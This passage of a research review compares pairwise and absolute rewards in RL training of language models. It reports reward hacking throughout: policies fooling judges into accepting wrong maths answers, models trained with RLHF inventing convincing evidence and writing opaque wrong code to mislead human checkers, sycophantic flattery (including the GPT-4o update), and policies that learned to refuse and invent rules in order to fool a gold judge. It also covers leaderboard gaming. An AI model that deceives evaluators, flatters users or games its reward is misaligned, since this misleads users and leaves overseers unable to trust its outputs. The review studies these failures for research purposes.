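Policies seem to exploit a weak judge sooner. When DeepMind's team weakened its judge further by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, exploitation began earlier. Letting the solver rebut the critic in a second turn made up for much of the loss.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes exploitation as worst when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether exploitation depends on the gap between them or only on the judge's quality. The study paired two small policies (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) with eight judges in 12 combinations. The policies solved school mathematics problems, and the judges gave absolute verdicts, answering yes or no to whether a solution was correct.

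The table shows five of the judges with the smaller policy. The second column gives the chance, before training, that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The last two columns give the share of the policy's wrong answers that the judge accepts, using a cut-off that initially accepts 80% of correct answers.

| Judge | Correct answer scored higher | Wrong answers accepted, start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 |
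|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74% | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83% | 27% | 89% |

Within each model family, policies fooled the larger judge less. Across all 12 combinations, policies also tended to fool judges less when those judges were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones (rank correlation −0.69). Size did not reliably predict how much a judge was fooled across families, as the last three rows show.

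Two pairs of policy-judge combinations, chosen in advance, were evidence against the idea that the gap determines how quickly the policy exploits the judge. For example, the gap was larger between the 0.5-billion policy and the 3-billion judge than between the 1.5-billion policy and the 7-billion judge. If a larger gap protected the judge, the smaller policy should have needed at least as long. Instead, the smaller policy took about 26 steps to get its judge to accept half of the wrong answers it would initially have rejected, while the larger policy took about 90. However, with only 12 combinations, Wang could not statistically separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's quality. Only one combination had a judge smaller than the policy, and that judge solved about as many problems as the policy did, so the study hardly tests the situation that concerned DeepMind.

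None of the 12 combinations raised accuracy on held-out problems by more than four percentage points on average, although the judges accepted more and more answers. With the answer key as the reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so it was capable of improving, but the smaller policy showed no clear gain.

Wang's judges were general models with no special training. The link between accuracy and resistance to exploitation may not hold for trained judges, since policies exploited the ones in Liu's study even though those judges agreed closely with the gold judge.

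A stronger judge can also make the same mistakes as a weaker one. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model solve school mathematics problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. The answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. A related 14-billion-parameter model, not used in the training, accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards. A panel of three models from different companies accepted 55%, even though all three had to agree.

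The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when the prompt only told it to recompute the result, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. With the second method as the reward, the policy did not learn to exploit the judge.

A second candidate answer does not have the same effect as the judge's own answer, because both candidates come from the policy and may contain the same error. It is also unclear whether writing its own answer first would protect a judge of open-ended work. Arena-Hard's instructions for hard prompts already require the judge to write an answer before evaluating the others, and the policy trained on comparisons still scored 86.2. Zhou's judge could reject any answer that didn't match its own number, but two good answers to an open-ended request rarely match.

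### What sets these cases apart

Most of the favourable experiments rewarded qualities visible in the output, such as natural colours or prose without padding. But a wrong solution to a mathematics problem can look exactly like a correct one. In Wang's study, the policy had to add 5, 8 and 28 pictures. It explained each step clearly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

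The size of this problem depends on how often the policy is wrong. Zhou points out that a judge's acceptance rate can exceed the policy's accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. At 20% accuracy, the gap can be at most 80 percentage points, and the observed gap was 74. When the same model could reason before answering, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap after training was under 9 points.

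But the difference between correctness and style does not explain all of these results. ByteDance's model improved at reasoning when trained on comparisons, and Liu's policies exploited their judges on general instructions, including requests for essays. ByteDance compared each output with a fixed answer prepared in advance, whereas DeepMind and Liu's team compared the policy's outputs with each other. This may matter because a policy that already beats the fixed answer in most comparisons has less to gain from exploiting a flaw in the judge.

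However, a fixed reference answer is not enough by itself. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company MiniMax trained a large reasoning model partly on open-ended tasks. A judge compared each output with a reference answer and scored it −1, 0 or 1 for being worse, similar or better. MiniMax had checked the judge against human preferences and trained it on verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places. The company had also tried to remove the judge's preference for long answers, using more varied training data and examples designed to fool it.

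These fixes often failed once reinforcement learning began. MiniMax therefore monitored length throughout training and recalibrated the judge whenever outputs grew longer without getting better. *MiniMax-M1* doesn't separate the results for comparisons from those for tasks where the same kind of judge checked answers against a known solution, so it can't show which format was affected more.

The length of training also matters, because a policy has to discover an exploit before it can use it. In Liu's runs with reasoning judges and absolute scores, the gold judge's evaluation rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, probably when the policies learned to refuse and invent rules. A run stopped at step 500 would have shown modest, steady progress. This is another reason to doubt favourable results from short runs, such as the one with driving videos, although steps are only roughly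 comparable across studies because they involve different amounts of data.

The favourable and unfavourable studies also differ in how they measured success. DeepMind used an answer key, which writing style cannot influence. Liu's team used a gold judge that the policy could exploit, and discovered this only by reading the outputs. Several of the favourable results, including those of *ArenaRL*, rely mainly on language models' judgements, and a policy like Liu's could have scored very well on such tests. This is less of a concern for the favourable studies that published samples or asked people to evaluate the outputs.

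## Can comparisons made by people be gamed?

People's comparisons can be gamed too. Models trained on them have learned to make wrong answers more convincing, and chatbots win votes on public leaderboards with longer answers, formatting and a cheerful tone. It is less clear whether people are harder to fool when they compare answers than when they judge them one at a time, because the main experiments each tested only one format.

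### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO and then asked people to check the models' work. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. 35 people hired through a freelancing site had three minutes to decide which option was right. The other model wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to check each one and could run their own tests.

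| Task | Source of the training reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model trained on people's evaluations of such answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The figures cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. After training, the evaluators accepted more than half of the wrong answers to the questions, which is worse than chance. Across all problems, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while accuracy barely changed.

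The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass every test that an evaluator wrote. The experiment's design partly explains this last result, because Wen and colleagues noticed that people wrote about two tests and then rewarded programs for passing two simple ones. But flawed rewards do seem to cause the misleading outputs. When the team rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

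The Arena votes in this experiment were comparisons, but the policy's reward was an absolute score, and the evaluators saw one output at a time. Wen's team left open whether other kinds of human feedback would be harder to exploit. Later evidence comes mostly from preference datasets and public votes, not from repeating the experiment with people choosing between two outputs.

An earlier study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), did ask people to compare optimised wrong answers with correct ones. For each of 266 common misconceptions, a model wrote 4,096 answers that agreed with the misconception, and the study kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Crowd-workers without internet access then chose between this answer and one that explained the mistake. They usually preferred the correct answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions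 got harder.

So a good correct answer helps people, even against a rival chosen from thousands. In training, though, often neither output is correct.

### A preference for agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. To see whether human comparisons reward it, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, and had GPT-4 describe them by 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a model that used those features to predict which answer people preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, although truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

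In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated deserved from undeserved agreement by using a language model to rate how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They compared three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowd-workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, users voted on answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment drew on annotators in five countries and aimed to capture diverse values.

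| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are hard to interpret because an answer that agrees with the user may simply be correct. The last column, which covers invalid moral or interpersonal claims, is more informative. Arena users who made such claims tended to prefer the answer that agreed with them, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the one that didn't. These subsets may be small, since the team's minimum was 100 comparisons, and unlike Sharma's analysis, the gaps don't adjust for other differences between the answers. Still, the same format produced very different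 results depending on who was comparing and what they were asked to do.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives two reasons why annotators might reward agreement. An agreeing answer can feel more supportive, even to someone who doesn't share the belief. Annotators may also share the user's misconception, so the agreeing answer looks correct to them. This second effect is weaker when someone other than the user labels the answers. Arena's voters are the users themselves, which may be part of why they did badly on invalid moral claims.

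Training can greatly amplify raters' small preference for agreement. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), to a first approximation, a policy drifts towards agreement if its agreeing answers have a higher average learned reward than its other answers. Suppose agreeing and correcting answers are otherwise equally attractive, and people pick the agreeing one 56% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gives agreeing answers a reward lead of about 0.24 points. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^2.4, or about 11, so a policy that started out agreeing half the time would end up agreeing 92% of the time.

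In real training, agreement competes with everything else that people reward, so optimizing for their preferences does not always make a model more sycophantic. Sharma's team found that some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before it began. Best-of-n sampling with Claude 2's reward model reduced two forms of sycophancy.

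### How votes become ratings

Public leaderboards are a much larger test of whether human comparisons can be gamed, and companies have a commercial reason to win them. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes.

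Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, estimating one strength for each language model instead of one score for each output. A language model can therefore get a rating without being compared with every other one, and a win against a strong opponent counts for more than a win against a weak one. Arena publishes the strengths on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

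The ratings measure what voters like, including presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate the two by adding style to the formula. For length alone, it becomes:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid( strength of A − strength of B + γ · z )

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Fitting the formula to the votes estimates both γ and the models' strengths. Suppose γ is 0.5 and A's answer is three times as long as B's. Then z is 0.5 and the length bonus is 0.25, so A would win 56% of votes even if the two models were equally strong. The formula attributes those extra wins to length, so they don't raise A's estimated strength.

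Li and colleagues also controlled for the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists, but length mattered most. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The correction may go too far, because answers are sometimes longer for a good reason, such as a worked explanation.

It also covers only the features someone thought to measure. Arena later added emojis and tone, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Controlling for these features as well as style lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly released version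 as a separate entry.

People also share some of the position bias found in model judges. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026, votes from a new source favoured the model on the left, and Arena corrected for this by adding another term to the formula. Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

### Private testing

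A company can also game the ratings by entering many models and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena's main leaderboard over three months before releasing Llama 4. Google tested ten in the same period. Arena did not require companies to publish the scores of variants they did not release.

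This is best-of-n selection with human voters as the judge, and it raises the winner's rating in two ways, one of which is luck. Singh's team entered the same model twice under different names. (Most of the team worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard.) The copies were rated 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the difference is easily within chance. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would on average be rated about 20 points too high.

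The other is that some variants really do please voters more. Two different versions of a larger model that the team entered scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models scored between them.

Arena disputed much of the study. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could enter several variants, and that larger companies entered more because they developed more. It estimated the boost from selection at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this disappears as new votes come in. It also rejected a simulated gain of 100 points because that number depended on a spread Singh's team chose arbitrarily.

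Arena is right that fresh votes remove the luck, but a company that tests several variants can still gain an advantage by choosing the one voters prefer. Arena argues that this advantage should remain because a benchmark should help companies find their best models. That argument holds only if the variant that wins the most votes is the best one. If it wins because it is more cheerful or agreeable, new voters will reward it for the same reasons.

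Singh's team also found that training on Arena data improved a model's results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark whose prompts come from Arena. Raising the share of Arena data in the model's training data from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that a language model judges this benchmark, so the result doesn't show how human voters would respond.

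Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score, with no option to withdraw, and limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let companies test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. Two rules limit what companies can gain from this. A score based on votes collected before a model's release stays "preliminary" until enough new votes come in, and a company that wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release.

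### Popular but not more accurate

In July 2026, Arena published a comparison of its votes with the factual accuracy of the answers. It extracted more than two million factual claims from the answers in about 170,000 votes and had AI agents search the web to estimate how likely each claim was to be true. Models' popularity and accuracy were only weakly correlated. Most of the top models by votes lost points as Arena gave accuracy more weight.

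The trend over time looks a little like reward hacking. Nearly every company's models have become more popular with voters, but only OpenAI's have also become steadily more accurate. SpaceXAI's recent models have improved too. But accuracy is only one part of quality. A model can avoid false claims by refusing to answer, while a long, useful answer has more chances to include one. The newer models may also have improved in ways that Arena didn't check. The audit therefore shows that votes are a poor guide to accuracy, but not that companies sacrificed accuracy to win them.

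Arena now offers a ranking that combines the two, with a default weight of 25% for accuracy, but at launch users had to switch it on.

### Thumbs up, thumbs down

Ratings of single answers have a similar weakness. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual answers. These ratings sometimes favour agreement, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

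The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it is unclear how much of the problem the ratings caused. Before release, OpenAI tested the model on a small group of users and looked at side-by-side comparisons as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and usage patterns. It doesn't report the comparisons separately, but says these tests suggested users liked the model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

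## What does a comparison leave out?

A comparison shows which of two outputs is better, but not whether either is good enough. Developers who want to know that have to add an absolute measure. Comparisons can also form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of scores can match a cycle, so some researchers handle cycles by treating training as a game between policies.

### The missing level

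Suppose a user asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult, which is 4 grams. The policy writes four answers of 6, 8, 10 and 12 grams. All four are dangerous, but a judge that compares them must still pick winners. If it ranks them by how close they are to the truth, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. After group normalisation, the 6-gram answer has an advantage of 1.34 and the 8-gram answer 0.45, so training makes two dangerous answers more likely. Four excellent answers to another question, ranked in the same way, would get the same win rates and advantages.

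When the reward is a response's win rate within its group, the average reward is always one half. A graph of it stays flat whether the policy is improving or getting worse, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop training.

Absolute scores can show how good the answers are. If a judge scores the four answers 4, 3, 2 and 1 out of ten, GRPO computes the same advantages as before, but the training program still has the scores, so it can record that the mean was only 2.5 or discard any group whose best answer scores below 5.

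Ranking bad answers can still be useful. Preferring 6 grams to 12 may eventually lead the policy to write the correct answer, 4, but only if the policy sometimes produces better answers and the judge recognises them.

### Anchors, checks and outside evaluators

Comparing answers with a fixed anchor measures their overall quality because the anchor doesn't improve along with the policy. If the anchor gives the correct dose, all four answers lose to it and get the same reward, so the group has no effect on training. As the policy improves, it beats the anchor more often, and developers can see the progress.

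Meta's chat characters show the difference between a changing opponent and a fixed one. Before the public launch, Nie and colleagues had people compare each new version of the model with the previous one. The new version always won narrowly, taking between 50.2% and 52.5% of comparisons. When people compared the versions with GPT-4o, the third version won 37.4% of the time and the seventh won 46.2%, so the model had clearly improved but still lost more often than it won.

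Comparing an answer with an anchor only shows how good it is relative to that anchor. If the anchor recommends 12 grams, an answer of 6 grams looks like a success. The choice of anchor can also change which policy looks best. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to compare answers from 20 language models, then ranked the models by their win rates against each of the 20. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in every list, though some of the changes may be swaps between models of nearly equal strength.

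A pass-or-fail check can set a minimum standard. For example, the training program can give an output zero reward if it fails the check and its win rate otherwise. Suppose the policy writes a confident but wrong answer of 6 grams, a dull but correct answer of 4 grams, and two worse answers that are also wrong, and the judge ranks them in that order. Without the check, the 6-gram answer gets the highest reward. With the check, the rewards are 0, 2/3, 0 and 0, so only the correct answer has a positive advantage. If all four answers fail, all the rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. But the check is itself an absolute judgement, so a policy can learn to exploit its errors too.

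Meta also runs safety checks outside the reward. A new version must pass automated tests and a review by people who try to provoke unsafe behaviour. The live product blocks unsafe messages from both users and characters.

Counting specific failures can also reveal problems that a win rate doesn't show. Meta's fifth version beat the fourth in comparisons, but the share of its responses that broke the character's instructions rose from 17.9% to 22.2%. A comparison gives one overall verdict, so a more entertaining model can win even if it follows instructions less well. Meta could see the problem because it measured violations separately, and by the eighth version the rate had fallen to 5.8%.

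An outside evaluator can show whether the policy is improving on a measure that the reward doesn't use. After the launch, Nie's team gave each new version to a random group of users for a week and compared their behaviour with that of users who kept the old version. Seven of eight versions raised engagement. The twelfth version did not, although the reward model had given it a high win rate.

Engagement is an imperfect measure of quality because people may spend more time with a character that flatters them. Nie's team also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, but found these models too easy to exploit as rewards in reinforcement learning, partly because users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

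The outside evaluator must also be hard for the policy to fool. The gold judge used by Liu and colleagues played no direct part in the reward, yet policies learned to fool it. Another language model is more likely to share the training judge's weaknesses than user behaviour or an answer key.

### Training on comparisons, rewarding with scores

Many systems benefit from comparisons in one stage of training and use absolute scores in another. In Meta's system, for example, the policy learns only from a pointwise reward model's scores, while a pairwise model helps to check progress. The pairwise model is slightly more accurate. On pairs where three annotators had agreed, it picked the same winner as they did 72.9% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the pointwise model.

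Scores learned from comparisons between responses to the same prompt aren't necessarily comparable across prompts. Nie's team tried to find difficult prompts by looking for low average scores, but the reward model gave systematically lower scores in longer conversations, so this method selected four times too many prompts from role-play and romantic chats. The team then switched to selecting prompts whose responses varied widely in score. This works better because it depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, which the comparisons determine.

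The same problem could affect another part of Meta's system. To build training data, the system generates several responses to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one if its score is above a fixed threshold. If scores are lower in long conversations, responses in those conversations are less likely to pass the threshold than equally good responses in short ones.

In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) first teach a judge of generated and edited pictures what each score means, using about 48,000 scored examples, and then teach it finer distinctions with about 4,000 comparisons. For each picture, the judge writes a checklist, marks every item as met or not met, and gives a score from 0 to 10, where 0 means unusable, 5 partially usable, and 8 generally usable with minor defects. A generated picture that lacks the core requested content gets 0, even if it is the best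 in its group.

Training the judge on those comparisons could have made its scores useless as absolute ratings. Suppose the judge gives the better of two pictures a 7 and the other a 6. The order is correct, but the Bradley-Terry formula predicts only a 73% chance that the first picture wins. If the judge changes the scores to 10 and 0, the prediction rises to almost 100%. Training tries to raise this prediction, so it keeps pushing the scores apart, even when both pictures deserve a middling score. Bai's team saw this happen and called it score polarisation.

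Their remedy was to stop rewarding the judge for a wider gap between the two pictures' scores once the gap is large enough. The judge scores each picture eight times without seeing the other. Each score for the better picture earns a reward of 1 if it exceeds the worse picture's average by a set margin, and 0 otherwise. Each score for the worse picture earns 1 if it falls below the better picture's average by the same margin, and 0 otherwise. With a margin of half a point, scores of 7 and 6 earn the full reward. The comparisons raised the judge's accuracy on one set of edited pictures from 53.0% to 58.2%.

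Bai and colleagues then used the judge's scores to reward image generators. They chose scores partly because they require fewer judge calls. A group of 24 pictures, a size they often used, needs 24 calls with scores but 276 with a full set of comparisons. They also worried about position bias. Before training, the model they built their judge from changed its verdict on 54.7% of pairs when the pictures swapped places. But its comparisons were only 51.4% accurate, barely better than guessing, so this is weak evidence of how well it would compare pictures after training for that task.

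The generators improved on nearly every benchmark, which shows that this mixed design works. But Bai's team didn't train any generators on comparisons, so the results don't show that the design works better than doing so or is harder to exploit.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Even people with perfectly consistent preferences can produce a circle when developers combine their votes. Suppose three readers rank three answers:

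| Reader | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Readers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, readers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and readers 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle, each with two-thirds support. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the same structure. A single judge could also produce a cycle if it compared answers on three criteria, such as accuracy, tone and brevity, and chose the one that was better on two of them.

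No score can represent these preferences, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. A Bradley-Terry model fits them best by giving all three the same score, which predicts that each wins half the time.

Small changes in the votes can then change the policy a lot. Suppose readers like the third make up 30% of the annotators and the other two kinds 35% each. The Bradley-Terry model gives B the highest score, so without a KL penalty the ideal policy always writes B, although 65% of annotators prefer A to B. If readers like the first make up the 30% instead, the ideal policy always writes C.

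Xu, Ruis and colleagues measured how often language-model judges produce such circles. For each instruction, the judge compared each pair of answers from three models in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were circular on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on which three models wrote the answers, and the rate was highest when the three were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were circular on 21% to 23% of instructions. A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce a circle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was nearly as inconsistent as chance.

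Position bias caused only some of these circles. GPT-4-Turbo also produced circles on instructions where swapping the answers never changed its verdict. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but made circles more common. Both judges are old, and newer ones may produce fewer circles. In the study by Zarei's group, circles were rare when swapping the summaries didn't change the verdicts.

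The circles largely disappeared when Xu, Ruis and colleagues averaged over all instructions, and with both presentation orders they found none among the 20 models' overall win rates. But reinforcement learning compares outputs for one prompt at a time, and outputs from the same policy are often similar in quality. A group of eight outputs contains 56 sets of three. If 8% of these were circular, a typical group would contain four or five circles. The damage is usually limited, because outputs in a circle tend to get similar rewards.

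### A policy that no rival beats

When no single answer beats all the others, developers can look for a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time. Munos and colleagues define it as the solution of a game:

best policy = the π that maximises the minimum over all rivals π′ of P(π beats π′)

One player chooses π, and the other chooses the policy that does best against it. If both play perfectly, each wins half the time and neither can gain by changing policy, so they are at a Nash equilibrium. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine people's preferences, call the same solution a minimax winner.

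For the three readers, the solution is to write A, B and C equally often. Let a, b and c be the probabilities with which a policy writes each answer. A rival that always writes A ties with A, beats B two-thirds of the time and beats C one-third of the time. Its chance of winning is

a/2 + 2b/3 + c/3 = 1/2 + (b − c)/6

A rival that always writes A wins more than half the time if b is larger than c, so the solution needs b ≤ c. The same reasoning gives c ≤ a for a rival that always writes B, and a ≤ b for one that always writes C. Together these conditions give a ≤ b ≤ c ≤ a, so all three must equal 1/3.

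This solution changes gradually as the votes change. Between the two cases with uneven groups of annotators, the policy that always writes the highest-scoring answer switches from B to C, while the game's solution shifts only from 40% A, 30% B and 30% C to 30% A, 40% B and 30% C.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a policy can find the solution by playing against itself, using essentially the same win-rate reward as *Pref-GRPO*.

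A weakness of self-play is that the policy may cycle between responses. If it mostly writes A, then C has the highest win rate, so training moves it towards C. Then B does best, and after that A again. Swamy's team proved only that the average of all the policies during training approaches the solution, so the latest policy may never settle.

Munos and colleagues address this by having the policy play against a blend of itself and the starting policy. They prove that, with a KL penalty, the latest policy's distance from the solution then shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. They assume that training can adjust each output's probability separately, which isn't true of a neural network. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) extends the theory to a more realistic kind of policy and proposes another way to stabilise self-play.

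In a test with three options and circular preferences, Swamy's team found that self-play came very close to the correct mixture, while policies trained on a reward model usually ended up choosing a single option, even though the team kept updating the reward model. The team's other experiments used simulated robots, not language models.

Munos's team trained language models to summarise Reddit posts and had a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the results:

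| Training method | Wins against the starting model | Wins against the self-play policy |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | 99.0% | 51.1% |
| Comparisons with the starting model | 94.3% | 21.1% |
| Comparisons with itself | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Comparisons with a blend, mostly itself | 98.2% | 59.2% |

The policy trained against the fixed starting model did much worse than the others, probably because its reward saturated. Absolute scores did about as well as self-play, but Munos and colleagues caution that they used different judges for the two methods and did not tune the settings for each.

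### When a hack wins the game

The game doesn't protect against a flaw in the judge that makes one kind of output beat everything else. Suppose the policy finds a fourth answer, D, which consists of false claims about its own quality, and the judge prefers it to A, B and C 90% of the time. Any policy that sometimes writes another answer loses to a rival that always writes D, so the only solution is to always write D. Swamy and colleagues point out that if some score explains all the preferences, the game has the same solution as maximising that score. A KL penalty can restrain the policy, but it can do that with absolute scores too.

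Munos's team suggests that optimising preferences directly could avoid reward hacking. One argument for this is that a Bradley-Terry model's scores can depend on which outputs were in its training data. If preferences are circular, for instance, an answer's score depends on how often it was compared with each of the others. A model that takes both outputs as input doesn't have to reduce all those comparisons to one number, so ideally its prediction for a pair stays correct as the policy changes. With limited data, it can still be wrong about unfamiliar outputs.

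The extra flexibility can even make a judge easier to exploit, according to *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026). In its example, a score for each of K possible responses explains the preferences. A model that learns scores can combine all K − 1 comparisons that involve a response, so random errors partly cancel, while a model that learns every pair separately has only the labels for that pair. With the same number of labels, the upper limit on the pairwise model's largest error is roughly √K times as high, or about four times as high for 16 responses. Real pairwise judges are neural networks that also learn from similar pairs, so the difference in practice may be much smaller.

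There is little evidence from training to settle the question. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) describes an earlier success with Direct Nash Optimization, a method based on the same game. A 7-billion-parameter model won 33% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for length. But GPT-4 Turbo had also labelled the training comparisons, so the result doesn't rule out that the model learned to exploit GPT-4 Turbo's preferences.
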